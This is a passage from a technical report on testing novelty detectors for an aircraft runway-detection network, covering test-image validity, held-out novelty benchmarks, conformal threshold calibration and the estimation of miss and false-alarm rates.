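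The test deliberately compares a detector's worst cases with ordinary nominal images, so an AUROC of 0.169 doesn't mean that MD misses most house numbers. The search also doesn't estimate how often the worst-case images would occur in operation. All the images were 32 by 32 pixels, so the ranking may not hold at the resolution of a landing camera.

The images found for one detector often fooled others of similar design, but OE and CSI, which are built differently, each detected the images the other handled worst. A team can therefore keep the images from one search as a permanent test set but should search again after replacing the detector.

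A search over fog also depends on the labels in the previous section, because the team has to limit the search to images that the detector must reject. If visibility could range from 1 to 20 kilometres, the search would probably end at a clear image and wrongly report that the detector had missed it.

Later work has used diffusion models both to generate test inputs and to detect novel ones. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) built 15 test generators from diffusion models and two older types of generative model, and searched for images that classifiers get wrong. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, used a diffusion model as the detector. They warn that such a model may reconstruct novel images at least as well as nominal ones, so they added a second score based on its internal features. If the test images come from a diffusion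 model similar to the detector, the detector might reconstruct them unusually well, which would distort the result.

Searching with diffusion models is also slow. Five thousand searches of 2,000 steps each require 10 million images. Loiseau and colleagues needed about 4 seconds per image on their graphics card, so generating that many on the same card would take more than a year. A runway team would have to run far fewer searches or use a faster generator.

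### Checking that the images are valid

A synthetic image is useful for testing a novelty detector if a person can recognise the intended scene, the scene could plausibly occur, and the image differs from the original only in the intended way. Studies of image generators for testing classifiers suggest that generated images don't always meet these conditions.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) ran five generators designed to find images that a classifier gets wrong. They asked 220 people to judge whether the images were valid, meaning that a person could confidently give them a label from the classifier's task. Two people judged each image. The table averages the generators' results, leaving out images on which the two people disagreed.

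| Task | Valid images | Valid images that kept their original label |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 79% |
| House numbers | 81% | 38% |
| ImageNet photographs | 88% | 93% |

Many of the apparent mistakes on house numbers were therefore not mistakes. One generator produced convincing house numbers but kept the original digit in only 9 percent of the valid images. One image that started as a 5 looked like a 1 to the people who checked it. The runway team would have the same problem if an edit moved the runway, because the tester would compare a correct box with an outdated label.

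Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validity checkers. Both rely on an autoencoder's reconstruction error, so they are novelty detectors themselves. The checkers accepted 84 percent of the generated images overall, and their verdicts matched people's 78 percent of the time.

The disagreements are direct evidence that such detectors can react to how software drew an image. The generator DeepJanus converts a digit into an outline, changes the outline and redraws it. It produced black-and-white images from coloured photographs of house numbers. People judged 61 percent of these images valid, but one detector accepted none and the other accepted 1 percent. A tester who used the images as examples of unfamiliar digit shapes would conclude that the detectors caught at least 99 percent of the novelties, but the detectors could have been responding to the missing colour and background.

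On ImageNet, the checkers made the opposite error and accepted every generated image. For one generator, people considered the images incoherent in 4 of the 10 cases where both people agreed. An automatic checker is a particularly poor filter for novelty tests because it may reject images that have a truly new feature.

Human review is more reliable for obvious faults. Loiseau and colleagues generated 23,040 street images with inserted objects, then picked out 656 good ones, rejecting those with clashing colours or only part of an animal. The 2024 comparison of test generators used 364 assessors, again with two per image. But people can overlook faint traces that a detector picks up. In the handwritten digits, slight noise in the black background hardly affected human judgement but led the automatic checkers to reject many images.

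To catch such traces, the tester can pass ordinary images through the same generator without making the intended change, then compare the detector's alarm rate on these images with its rate on the changed ones. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 5 percent of the original runway images, on 60 percent of images in which a generative model has painted the stripes red, and on 55 percent of images in which the same model has redrawn the stripes in white. The redrawing then accounts for most of the alarms, and the red colour adds only 5 percentage points.

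Loiseau and colleagues ran a control of this kind by inserting ordinary cars, which the networks had seen in training. The networks responded to these cars much as they did to real ones and quite differently than to inserted unknown objects, so the insertion itself probably had little effect. Even simple corruptions need this control. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their corrupted images with light JPEG compression, so a noisy image also has slight compression damage. The clear images should go through the same compression before a detector scores them.

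The runway component has an unusual version of this problem because most of its training images are synthetic. A detector trained on them may raise an alarm on every photograph from a real aircraft, simply because it comes from a camera. The team needs to test the detector on real photographs of ordinary runways to find out whether this happens.

The most convincing check is to compare synthetic novelties with real ones. Loiseau and colleagues found that the networks' detection results on the 656 selected images correlated at about 0.8 with their results on real unknown objects in a public set of road photographs. The correlation was somewhat weaker with all 23,040 images. The team could cover the stripes of a closed runway with red sheeting, photograph them from the air, and compare the detector's scores with those for synthetic red stripes at the same distances. The team can't do this for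 every entry on its list, so it should choose the dimensions where a miss would be most dangerous.

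## Testing on held-out novelties

The runway team now has images of red stripes, vehicles and other novelties, and must decide which ones the designers may use to adjust the detector and which to keep for the final test. If the designers adjust the detector on some images of red stripes and the team tests it on others, a good result shows only that the detector finds a novelty the designers already knew about. The team should therefore hold out whole kinds of novelty rather than a random share of the images.

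Few researchers have a purpose-made collection of novelties, so most build their tests from existing datasets, in one of two ways.

### Withheld classes and borrowed datasets

One way to test a detector is to withhold some classes of a dataset from training and treat them as novel, as Garrepalli did with four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The known and novel photographs come from one collection, with the same size and similar processing, so a detector can't use differences in these to separate them. But datasets made for classification usually show one large object in the middle of the frame, so a new class changes most of the picture and a detector can succeed by responding to the image as a whole. Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) argue in *NovelCraft* that these tests represent a best case. A detector that flags a close-up of a truck could still miss the same truck from 2 nautical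 miles away.

The other way is to use a second dataset as the novelty, such as photographs of city streets for the runway network. This supplies thousands of novel images with little effort, but besides their subject, the two datasets also differ in camera, resolution, colour and compression. A detector might get a near-perfect AUROC on the street photographs just by measuring how much of each image is green, and it would then fail to detect a truck on the tarmac.

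Running a crude detector on the same test is an easy way to check for this shortcut. If average colour alone separates the nominal images from the novel ones, a high score can't show that a more sophisticated detector responds to the images' content.

### A third dataset

Borrowed datasets cause a further problem when designers tune a detector on the same dataset they test it on. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, separated these steps by using three datasets:

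1. Choose one dataset as nominal and split it into training, validation and test images. Prepare the method on the training images, for instance by training a classifier on the dataset's classes.
2. Choose a second dataset as the known novelty. Set the detector's threshold, and anything else that is adjustable, to separate the nominal validation images from this dataset.
3. Choose a third dataset, which played no part in the first two steps. Measure how accurately the detector separates it from the nominal test images, giving equal weight to each.
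4. Repeat with every compatible choice of datasets and average the results.

A hypothetical runway example shows what the third dataset adds. Suppose the team trains a network to separate clear images from foggy ones, and it scores 99 percent on each in a two-dataset test. The network has learned to measure contrast, so it also labels 99 percent of clear images with a truck as nominal. On an even mix of truck images and ordinary clear images, its accuracy is (99 + 1)/2 = 50 percent, the same as guessing.

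Shafaei and colleagues used seven image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to small photographs, and added random noise as a further novelty. They tested each method on 308 combinations of three datasets and, for comparison, on 46 pairs. A network trained directly to separate nominal images from the known novelty was almost perfect on the pairs, but averaged only 68 percent accuracy when the novelties came from a third dataset. If it raised hardly any false alarms, it must have missed about 64 percent of these new novelties.

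Methods with more freedom to fit the known novelty generally lost more accuracy. A threshold on a classifier's highest probability has one adjustable number, while a network trained to separate two datasets has millions. ODIN, the best method on the larger images, also applies a threshold to the highest probability, after slightly changing the image and rescaling the classifier's outputs. Its average accuracy was below 80 percent.

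Results on small, simple images were a poor guide to results on other images. Comparing an image's raw pixels with those of its nearest training examples worked as well as any other method on 784-pixel images, but performed close to chance on larger photographs. Several methods also detected novelties better with an older network design than with a newer one, even though the newer one classified the images more accurately.

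The third dataset prevents designers from tuning to the test novelty. But if both borrowed datasets look unlike the nominal one, a detector tuned on the first may still detect the second through a shortcut, such as its colours or compression.

The runway team can avoid this by applying the same scheme to kinds of novelty from its own images. With five kinds, it can tune on each kind in turn and test on each of the other four, which gives 20 pairings. The kinds should have as little in common as possible, because tuning on orange stripes and testing on red ones would recreate the original problem.

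### How much the choice of test problems matters

Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, ran eight detection algorithms on 25,685 test problems to find out what drives the results. They made the problems from 19 public datasets of numerical measurements, treating some classes, or one end of a range of values, as anomalies. They varied four properties:

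- Point difficulty is how closely the anomalies resemble the normal points. The researchers trained a classifier on the true labels and recorded how much probability it gave to the wrong one.
- Relative frequency is the share of anomalies in the data, which they set at levels from 0.1 to 10 percent.
- Semantic variation is how much the anomalies differ from one another. Many similar anomalies can form a dense cluster, which an algorithm that looks for sparse regions will miss.
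- Irrelevant features carry no information about which points are anomalous. The researchers added them until the average distance between points had grown by a factor of up to 2. Distance grows with the square root of the number of features, so doubling it takes four times as many.

To measure semantic variation, they compared the variance of the normal points, *σₙ²*, with that of the anomalies, *σₐ²*:

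clusteredness = log( *σₙ²* / *σₐ²* ).

This is positive when the anomalies are more tightly packed than the normal points.

On 41 percent of the problems, no algorithm had an AUROC clearly better than that of a random ordering. After discarding such problems, Emmott and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted each result from the algorithm, the source dataset and the four properties. The full model explained 50 percent of the variation in AUROC and 64 percent of the variation in average precision, which is higher when true anomalies get the highest scores. The researchers then left out one factor at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of explained variation the model lost each time.

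| Factor left out | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 24.0 | 11.9 |
| All four properties | 18.0 | 40.2 |
| Relative frequency only | 7.1 | 22.7 |
| Choice of algorithm | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Point difficulty only | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant features only | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Semantic variation only | 1.1 | 3.8 |

For AUROC, the source dataset mattered almost five times as much as the algorithm. Emmott and colleagues describe the dataset as more important than all four properties together, but their figures support this only for AUROC. For average precision, the four properties mattered far more than the dataset. These effect sizes also depend on how widely the researchers varied each property, and they varied relative frequency over a hundredfold range.

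The choice of problems could change which algorithm performed best. Isolation Forest, which scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the others, was best overall. On problems without added irrelevant features, a density-based method had a typical AUROC of about 0.81, against 0.79 for Isolation Forest. With many irrelevant features, the density-based method fell to 0.63 and Isolation Forest only to 0.69. The researchers also picked four source datasets to show how easily someone could manipulate a comparison. On those four, the density-based method scored highest on AUROC and a third algorithm scored highest on average precision.

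A trivial algorithm that scores each point by its distance from the average of the data did better than two of the eight algorithms. Isolation Forest's AUROC was typically only about 11 percent higher than the trivial algorithm's.

Unlike the runway problem, these experiments used data with no more than 200 features and gave the algorithms normal points and anomalies mixed together without labels. Anomalies could therefore distort what an algorithm learned to treat as normal, which helps explain why their frequency mattered. A runway detector learns from nominal images, so it has this problem only if those images include some novelties.

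The team can still vary the same properties. It could adjust point difficulty by changing the stripes gradually from white through pink to red, and increase semantic variation by including more kinds of novelty. If the team reported only a single average over the available images, a reader couldn't tell whether a high score came from a good detector or an easy test.

### Test images that are not novel

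Borrowed datasets sometimes contain the known classes. For example, a photograph of an unfamiliar plant might also show a bee, which is one of ImageNet's thousand classes. Accepting the photograph is defensible, but the test counts it as a miss.

If *c* is the share of contaminated images, *m* the true miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the test gives

measured miss rate = (1 − *c*)*m* + *c*(1 − *f*),

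assuming that contaminated images raise alarms as often as other nominal ones. With 20 percent contamination, a true miss rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the measured miss rate is 27 percent. Even a detector that never missed a true novelty would appear to miss 19 percent. Designers who tried to reduce that figure would be teaching the detector to reject known classes.

*In or Out?* (2023) introduced NINCO, a cleaner test set for ImageNet, and cleaned parts of older sets. NINCO has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and its creators inspected every image for known objects, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). A second curated set, ImageNet-OOD, has about 31,800 images from 637 classes.

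Without contamination, many detectors worked better than researchers had thought. But *In or Out?* also reports that most methods are unreliable when paired with an arbitrary classifier, and many combinations failed even its unit tests. A good result with one network is therefore weak evidence that the same detector will work with the runway network.

The runway team has to check whether the novelties it held out also appear in the training images. Some images in its "unfamiliar marking" set may show a marking that is also on one of the 22 training runways. The training images may also contain a vehicle that nobody labelled because the task was only to find the runway. In that case the vehicles in the test set aren't novel, although the team believes it held them out.

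### Several kinds of novelty at once

A monitor may catch the errors from one threat and miss those from another, so testing it on only one kind of novelty is of limited use. A landing system, for example, could encounter both a truck and a strange marking. Ferreira and colleagues want engineers to test a monitor on every threat they identify in their safety analysis.

Feeney and colleagues built a test with many kinds of novel object in a modified version of the video game Minecraft, where a software agent gathers materials to make a pogo stick. They changed the game in 53 ways, most of which add one new type of object. Four of these changes count as normal, five are available for tuning the detector, and the remaining 44 appear only in the final test. This split follows the principle of the three-dataset test, but all the images come from one source, so a detector can't rely on differences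 between collections.

The new objects are often at the edge of the scene or partly hidden. The best of the five detectors had an AUROC of 0.745. When the researchers set thresholds so that four out of five alarms were correct, every detector caught less than 3 percent of the novel images.

The test also leaves out images in which the new object covers less than 1 percent of the pixels. In an image from the landing dataset, 1 percent of the pixels is a square about 255 pixels wide, so the same rule would exclude many distant trucks. The runway team would need to keep those images and report the results by object size.

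*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) describes a test whose novelties differ more in nature. Its dataset, Novel Snapshot Serengeti, contains 163,560 images from wildlife cameras in Tanzania. The nominal images show a single known species in daylight, with all the animals either standing or moving. The novel images differ in one controlled way, such as an unknown species or a night-time scene, which makes it easier to tell what a detector responded to.

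The accompanying system combines several novelty scores. Some come from classifiers of species and activity. Another measures density in an early layer of the network and is meant to detect changes in lighting or weather. The system's AUROC varied greatly between kinds of novelty.

| Kind of novelty | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Night | 1.00 |
| Two or more known species together | 0.96 |
| Dawn or dusk | 0.84 |
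| Unknown species | 0.83 |
| Snow, added by software | 0.74 |
| Unknown activity | 0.71 |
| Fog, added by software | 0.56 |
| Two known activities together | 0.00 |

The average is 0.71, but the results include both a perfect score and a complete failure. An AUROC of 0.00 would mean that every image with two activities scored lower than every nominal image. A result this extreme may be an artefact of the calculation, but the system did fail to detect the novelty in that trial. It also falsely detected novelty in the one trial that contained none, so the runway team should include novelty-free runs in its own test.

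Tematelewo points out that three of the four new environments (dawn or dusk, snow, and fog) also appeared in the tuning data. The results for those three are therefore not clean tests of unseen novelty. The overlap doesn't explain the best result, perfect detection of night, because night was not in the tuning data.

The dataset's split also guards against leaks between related pictures. The cameras take three pictures, one second apart, and the researchers kept each sequence on one side of the split. The runway team should likewise keep frames from the same approach together, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

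Each trial contains only one type of novelty, and none tests cameras at new locations. Both omissions matter because the aircraft will land at airports that are missing from the training data, where an unfamiliar marking and a dirty camera view could occur together.

### Where the public benchmarks stand

OpenOOD is a public benchmark that fixes the nominal and novel datasets so that researchers can compare detectors on the same test. Pasarkar and Dieng tested their diversity-based score on it in May 2026. The benchmark divides novel datasets into "near" ones, which are hard to distinguish from the nominal images, and "far" ones, which are easier. Designers tune their detectors on images of random noise instead of the test novelties. Pasarkar and Dieng concede that noise may not represent the novelties that occur in deployment.

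The table gives miss rates on the ImageNet part of the benchmark at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, averaged over three types of network. It compares the paper's method with the simplest one, a threshold on the classifier's highest probability.

| Novel images | Group | Diversity score | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | Near | 76% | 81% |
| NINCO | Near | 47% | 65% |
| Textures | Far | 30% | 59% |
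| OpenImage-O | Far | 29% | 52% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 13% | 41% |

The newer method is much better on the far datasets but only slightly better on SSB-Hard, where it still misses three-quarters of the novel images. An average over all five would hide this difference.

In this benchmark too, results depend on the network. SCALE, a method that rescales a network's internal activity, beat the diversity score on one common network. But on average across all three networks, it missed 70 percent of the novel images, while the simple threshold missed 60 percent.

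*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) presents a newer, harder test that takes its novel images from ImageNet's own validation set, and compares 21 detectors on this test and earlier ones. The lowest miss rate on the new test was 65.0 percent, compared with 16.9 percent on NINCO and 18.8 percent on ImageNet-OOD. On the uncleaned versions of 11 older datasets, the lowest rates ranged from 1.2 to 48.2 percent. These are the best results for each dataset, so they look better than the averages in the table above.

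The new images come from the same collection as the nominal ones, which removes many of the incidental differences between datasets. If detectors had been exploiting those differences on older tests, that would explain the large gap in miss rates. The gap could also arise because the new images resemble known classes more closely, and miss rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

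### When the model has already seen the novelty

All these tests rely on the detector's features having been learned without examples of the held-out novelties. This is doubtful when the detector uses a model pretrained on web images. The runway team can remove every red stripe from its own training data, but the pretraining collection may include photographs of red markings, perhaps even those in the test set. Some of the largest gains in Li and colleagues' comparison came from models with this kind of overlap.

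"Novel" is ambiguous until the team says which data it is comparing against. An image might be absent from the pretraining collection even though other images of its kind are common there, and that kind might still be absent from the runway images. A specification should define novelty relative to a named dataset, for example as "kinds of marking that don't appear in the runway training set", and state separately what the team knows about the pretraining data.

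A test can be fair even if the detector was exposed to the held-out novelty earlier. If the deployed detector has the same pretraining, it will have the same advantage when a red stripe appears in operation. The danger is that the team's held-out novelties are ones people have already thought of, which are probably more common on the web than novelties nobody expects.

Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of novelties of kinds that appear in its pretraining data and 40 percent of other novelties. If 90 percent of the test novelties are of kinds that appear in the pretraining data, the measured miss rate is 13 percent. If only 50 percent of the novelties in operation are of those kinds, the miss rate in operation is 25 percent.

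The cleanest way to measure the effect is to control the pretraining. Dietterich and Guyer did this on a small scale in their experiment with extra training classes. They kept the novel classes out of training, so exposure to those classes can't explain the improvement. The experiment would be hard to repeat with a large web-trained model, because each version would need its own expensive pretraining.

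A team that can't control the pretraining can partly compensate. If the developer has published the data, the team can search it for copies of the test images and for similar scenes, then report separate miss rates for the kinds of novelty it finds there and the kinds it doesn't. If the data is secret, the team can photograph runways repainted after the developer finished collecting the data. The pretraining data can't contain those photographs, but it may contain older ones of similar paint elsewhere.

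The team could also invent a marking that no airport uses and add it to the test images. The pattern as a whole would be new even to a web-trained model, but its colours and shapes would be familiar, so a miss would be more informative than a detection.

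## Setting the threshold and measuring errors

The runway team still has to choose the score above which the system rejects an image. It has thousands of ordinary images and very few novel ones. The ordinary images are enough to limit false alarms, but they can't show how often the system misses novel ones.

### A threshold from nominal images

The team first sets aside nominal images that were not used to train the network or the detector. Training images are unsuitable because many detectors give them unusually low scores. For instance, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training example gives every training image a score of zero.

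The team then scores these calibration images and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of them scores above it. With 1,000 images and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the 50th highest score, which is the 95 percent quantile of the nominal scores.

Conformal calibration is a version of this rule with a guarantee that holds for any number of images. For *n* calibration images and a permitted false-alarm rate *f*, the team calculates

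*k* = *f*(*n* + 1), rounded down,

and sets *τ* to the *k*-th highest calibration score. The guarantee comes from ranking. If a new nominal image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds *τ* only if it takes one of the top *k* places, so

P(false alarm) ≤ *k*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *f*.

Neither the shape of the score distribution nor the quality of the detector matters. However, *k* must be at least 1, so the team needs at least 1/*f* − 1 images, which is 99 for a false-alarm rate *f* of 1 percent.

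Christensen and colleagues chose their membership threshold *ζ* with this rule. On synthetic domains with known boundaries, a target of 5 percent produced observed rates between 4.9 and 5.2 percent.

### How many nominal images

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 99 images, the threshold is the highest score in the set. The chance that a set contains no image from the top 1 percent of nominal scores is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37 percent, and the true false-alarm rate is then above 1 percent.

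A safety engineer will usually want confidence in the one threshold that the team installs. Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg (2021), in *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation*, use a standard result for this. The share of nominal inputs that score below the *m*-th lowest of *n* independent scores follows a beta distribution with parameters *m* and *n* + 1 − *m*, whatever the detector. For the highest score, *m* = *n*, and the result reduces to

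P(true false-alarm rate > *f*) = (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of nominal inputs exceed the highest calibration score, the team needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1,

which means 299 independent images. The requirement grows in proportion as the permitted rate falls.

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Images for the average guarantee | Images for 95% confidence |
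|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

If the team sets the threshold at the highest score, a single strange image, such as a foggy one mislabeled as clear, can make the threshold far too high. The team can instead use the second-highest score if it collects 473 images, or the third-highest if it collects 628.

These numbers only keep the false-alarm rate from being too high. A rate far below the limit is also undesirable, because the threshold is then higher than necessary and the detector misses more. Umsonst and colleagues therefore calculate how many scores are needed to keep the rate close to its target. Their tightest formula requires 2,180 independent scores to keep the rate between 4 and 6 percent with 95 percent confidence.

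### Video frames and changing conditions

All these calculations require independent images, but consecutive video frames are far from independent. At 30 frames per second, 299 frames cover ten seconds of one approach to one runway.

In a simulation, Umsonst and colleagues set 1,000 thresholds, each from 2,180 scores, and counted how many gave a false-alarm rate outside 4 to 6 percent. When the scores were independent, 4.2 percent of the thresholds fell outside this range, close to the 5 percent the theory permits. When the scores came from a detector that adds up recent deviations, which makes each score depend on the previous one, 34.1 percent did.

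To remedy this, they record more data than necessary and draw the calibration scores from it at random, so that few of them are neighbours. When they tried this on a small laboratory heater, drawing 2,180 scores from a record of nearly four hours, 4.6 percent of thresholds fell outside the band.

Random selection works for one long record of a steady process, but it can't make up for having too few runways. The validation set of Dario and colleagues has 1,458 images of only five runways, and images of the same runway are much alike. If all 1,458 were independent, setting the threshold at the highest score would limit the false-alarm rate to 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the team counts only one image per runway, the limit is 45 percent. The actual limit is somewhere between the two, and the team can't determine it without images of more runways.

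The ranking argument also fails if conditions drift after calibration. Suppose nominal scores follow a normal distribution and the team sets the threshold for 1 percent false alarms. If dust on the lens later raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4 percent. If it raises every score by a full standard deviation, the rate rises to 9.2 percent. Christensen and colleagues did not test their thresholds under such a shift.

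The four-feature detector in the runway experiment probably had this kind of problem. Even if its limits flag 1 percent at each end of all four features, it should raise an alarm on at most 8 percent of images like those of the 22 training runways. It raised an alarm on 19 percent of uncorrupted images of other runways. Images outside the ODD may explain part of the difference, but the change of runways is a likely cause too.

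The team can watch for drift by recalibrating on recordings from recent landings. But if a new kind of marking has become common in those recordings, recalibration will raise the threshold until the detector accepts that marking.

### Why nominal images cannot bound misses

Suppose the team replaces its detector with a random-number generator and calibrates the threshold on 299 independent nominal images as before. The team can still be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 percent, but the generator misses about 99 percent of novel images of every kind. Calibration on nominal images alone cannot distinguish the generator from an excellent detector.

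A real detector can be excellent on one novelty and no better than the generator on another. For example, fog might raise every score above the threshold while red stripes leave the scores unchanged. The nominal scores are the same in both cases, so the team can't use them alone to bound misses. It also needs some data that contains novelties, even if nobody has labelled them.

### Estimating misses from an unlabelled mixture

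*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for using such data. It needs a clean set of nominal examples and an unlabelled mixture in which a known share *α* of the examples is novel. The method was motivated by a survey of freshwater insects, where biologists have clean examples of the known species and a reasonable estimate of how many specimens in a new sample will belong to other species. For the runway team, the mixture could be recordings from ordinary flights.

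Let *F₀(x)* be the share of nominal inputs with a score of at most *x*, and let *Fₐ(x)* and *Fₘ(x)* be the same shares for novel inputs and for the mixture. The mixture consists of its nominal and novel parts, so

*Fₘ(x)* = (1 − *α*)*F₀(x)* + *αFₐ(x)*.

The team can measure *Fₘ* and *F₀*, and it knows *α*. Subtracting the nominal part and dividing by the share of novelties gives

*Fₐ(x)* = (*Fₘ(x)* − (1 − *α*)*F₀(x)*) / *α*.

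At *x* = *τ*, this is the miss rate. Liu and colleagues use the highest threshold that keeps the estimated miss rate at or below a chosen limit *q*, because a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms.

In an invented example, 10 percent of the mixture is novel:

| Threshold | Clean images at or below it | Mixture at or below it | Estimated miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 72.5% | 5% | 20% |
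| 0.6 | 90% | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 87.5% | 20% | 5% |

No one has labelled any novel images. To miss at most 5 percent of novelties, the team has to set the threshold at 0.5 and accept false alarms on a fifth of ordinary images.

Dividing by *α* magnifies every measurement error. If chance variation made the mixture's share at 0.6 come out as 83 percent instead of 82, the estimated miss rate would be 20 percent instead of 10. Small values of *α* therefore require very large samples. Liu and colleagues proved that if the clean set and the mixture each contain *n* independent examples, with

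*n* > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − *δ*))) · (1/*ε*)² · ((2 − *α*)/*α*)²,

then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the miss rate is at most *q* + *ε*. Here *ε* is an allowance for sampling error. The table applies the formula with *q* = *ε* = *δ* = 0.05, which gives 95 percent confidence of catching at least 90 percent of novelties.

| Share of novelties in the mixture | Examples needed in each set |
|---|---|
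| 50% | 7,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |
| 0.01% | 350 billion |

The method needs far fewer examples in practice than the theorem requires. Liu and colleagues tested it on artificial data with nine measurements per example. Each novelty had three or four of these measurements shifted by three standard deviations. They scored the examples with Isolation Forest, aimed to catch 95 percent of novelties, and repeated each setting 100 times. The table gives the average share of novelties caught.

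| Share of novelties | 100 examples per set | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.0% |

With 10 percent novelties and 10,000 examples, the method reached its target on average. In 95 of the 100 runs, it achieved a detection rate that the theorem would guarantee only with about 860,000 examples.

The guarantee limits the rate of missed novelties however poor the detector is, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. On six smaller benchmark datasets, false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 percent. The rate was much higher on photographs. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 classes of small photographs, treated 800 other classes as novel, and scored images by the classifier's highest probability. With 40 percent novelties and a target of detecting 98 percent of them, the method caught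 97.6 percent of novel images and raised false alarms on 76.6 percent of nominal ones.

### Testing the assumptions

A team will rarely know *α* exactly. Liu and colleagues show that an upper bound *α′* is enough, provided that novel inputs are at least as likely as nominal ones to exceed any given threshold. With the bound in place of the true share, the estimate becomes a blend of the novel and nominal distributions:

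*F′ₐ(x)* = (*α*/*α′*) *Fₐ(x)* + (1 − *α*/*α′*) *F₀(x)*.

Nominal inputs have lower scores, so the blend overstates the miss rate and the method sets a lower threshold than necessary. This errs on the side of safety but raises more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overestimated the share by 0.2 to 1 percentage point, detection improved by 1 to 5 points and the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 points.

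A loose bound makes the method useless. The runway team could inspect 299 random images from its recordings, find nothing novel, and conclude with 95 percent confidence that novelties make up at most 1 percent. But if the true share is 1 in 10,000, the blend is 99 percent nominal. To bring the estimated miss rate down to 5 percent, the team would have to lower the threshold until about 95 percent of ordinary images raised an alarm.

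Underestimating the share is dangerous. In the invented example, a team that believed the share was 8 percent instead of 10 would calculate a miss rate of −10 percent at a threshold of 0.6. A negative estimate counts as meeting the limit, so the team would accept a threshold that misses 10 percent of novelties. Liu and colleagues had not found a method that guarantees a valid upper bound on the share from the data.

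The nominal images in the mixture must also have the same distribution as the clean set. If the clean images come from last summer and the recordings from this winter, the method attributes the seasonal difference to novelties. With *α* = 0.1, a shift of 1 percentage point in the nominal part changes the estimated miss rate by 9 points.

The most restrictive assumption is that later novelties come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, though they may be more or less frequent. If the recordings contain fog and vehicles but no red stripes, the guarantee doesn't apply to the first runway with red stripes. Liu and colleagues also exclude adversaries, who can choose their novelties after seeing the detector. The guarantee covers novelties in total, so a detector can meet a 95 percent requirement while missing every example of a kind that makes up 5 percent of them.

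The insect survey meets these conditions much better than a landing system does. New specimens are common, biologists examine every alarm, and next month's unknown species will probably resemble this month's.

### When novelties are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of novel images and raises false alarms on 5 percent of nominal ones, and one image in 10,000 is novel. A million images then produce the following:

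| | Images | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Nominal | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are true, or about 0.2 percent. In general, for a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

share of true alarms = *αd* / (*αd* + (1 − *α*)*f*).

When *α* is tiny, improving *d* hardly helps. Catching every novelty would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 0.19 to 0.20 percent. To make half of the alarms true at the same detection rate, the team would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,500. Confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 31,500 independent nominal images.

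People stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false. Umsonst and colleagues cite a survey of 460 anaesthetists who had deliberately switched off an alarm, in which 68.2 percent gave too many false alarms as a reason. In the landing system, each false alarm hands control to the pilot. At 140 knots, the approach from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles lasts 75 seconds. If the detector checked one image per second and its errors were independent, 98 percent of ordinary approaches would include at least one false alarm. Errors on successive images are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but a per-image false-alarm rate that looks small can still be intolerable over a whole flight.

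The AUROC hides this problem because it compares one novel image with one nominal image, as if they were equally common. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector that flags 95 percent of novel images and 5 percent of nominal ones has an AUROC of 0.99. Raising its threshold until half of its alarms are true reduces detection to 21 percent of novel images.

The AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including ones that nobody would use. Consider two invented detectors whose nominal scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1:

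- Detector A gives half of the novel images a score above 1 and scores the other half like nominal images.
- Detector B spreads its scores for novel images evenly from 0.5 to 1.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.75. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the threshold is 0.99, and A catches 50.5 percent of novelties while B catches 2 percent. Feeney and colleagues found a similar pattern among real detectors in Minecraft, where simpler methods could beat those with the best area-under-the-curve scores when false alarms had to be rare. A team should therefore report the miss rate at the false-alarm rate it intends to use, along with its estimate of how common novelties are.

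### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Miss rates and false-alarm rates count every accepted novel image and every rejected nominal image as an error. But the effect of an alarm on the whole landing system depends on what the network would have done with the image. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures that take this into account. For each input, the measures add up the future safety and future progress of the mission that would follow from the component's output, with and without the monitor.

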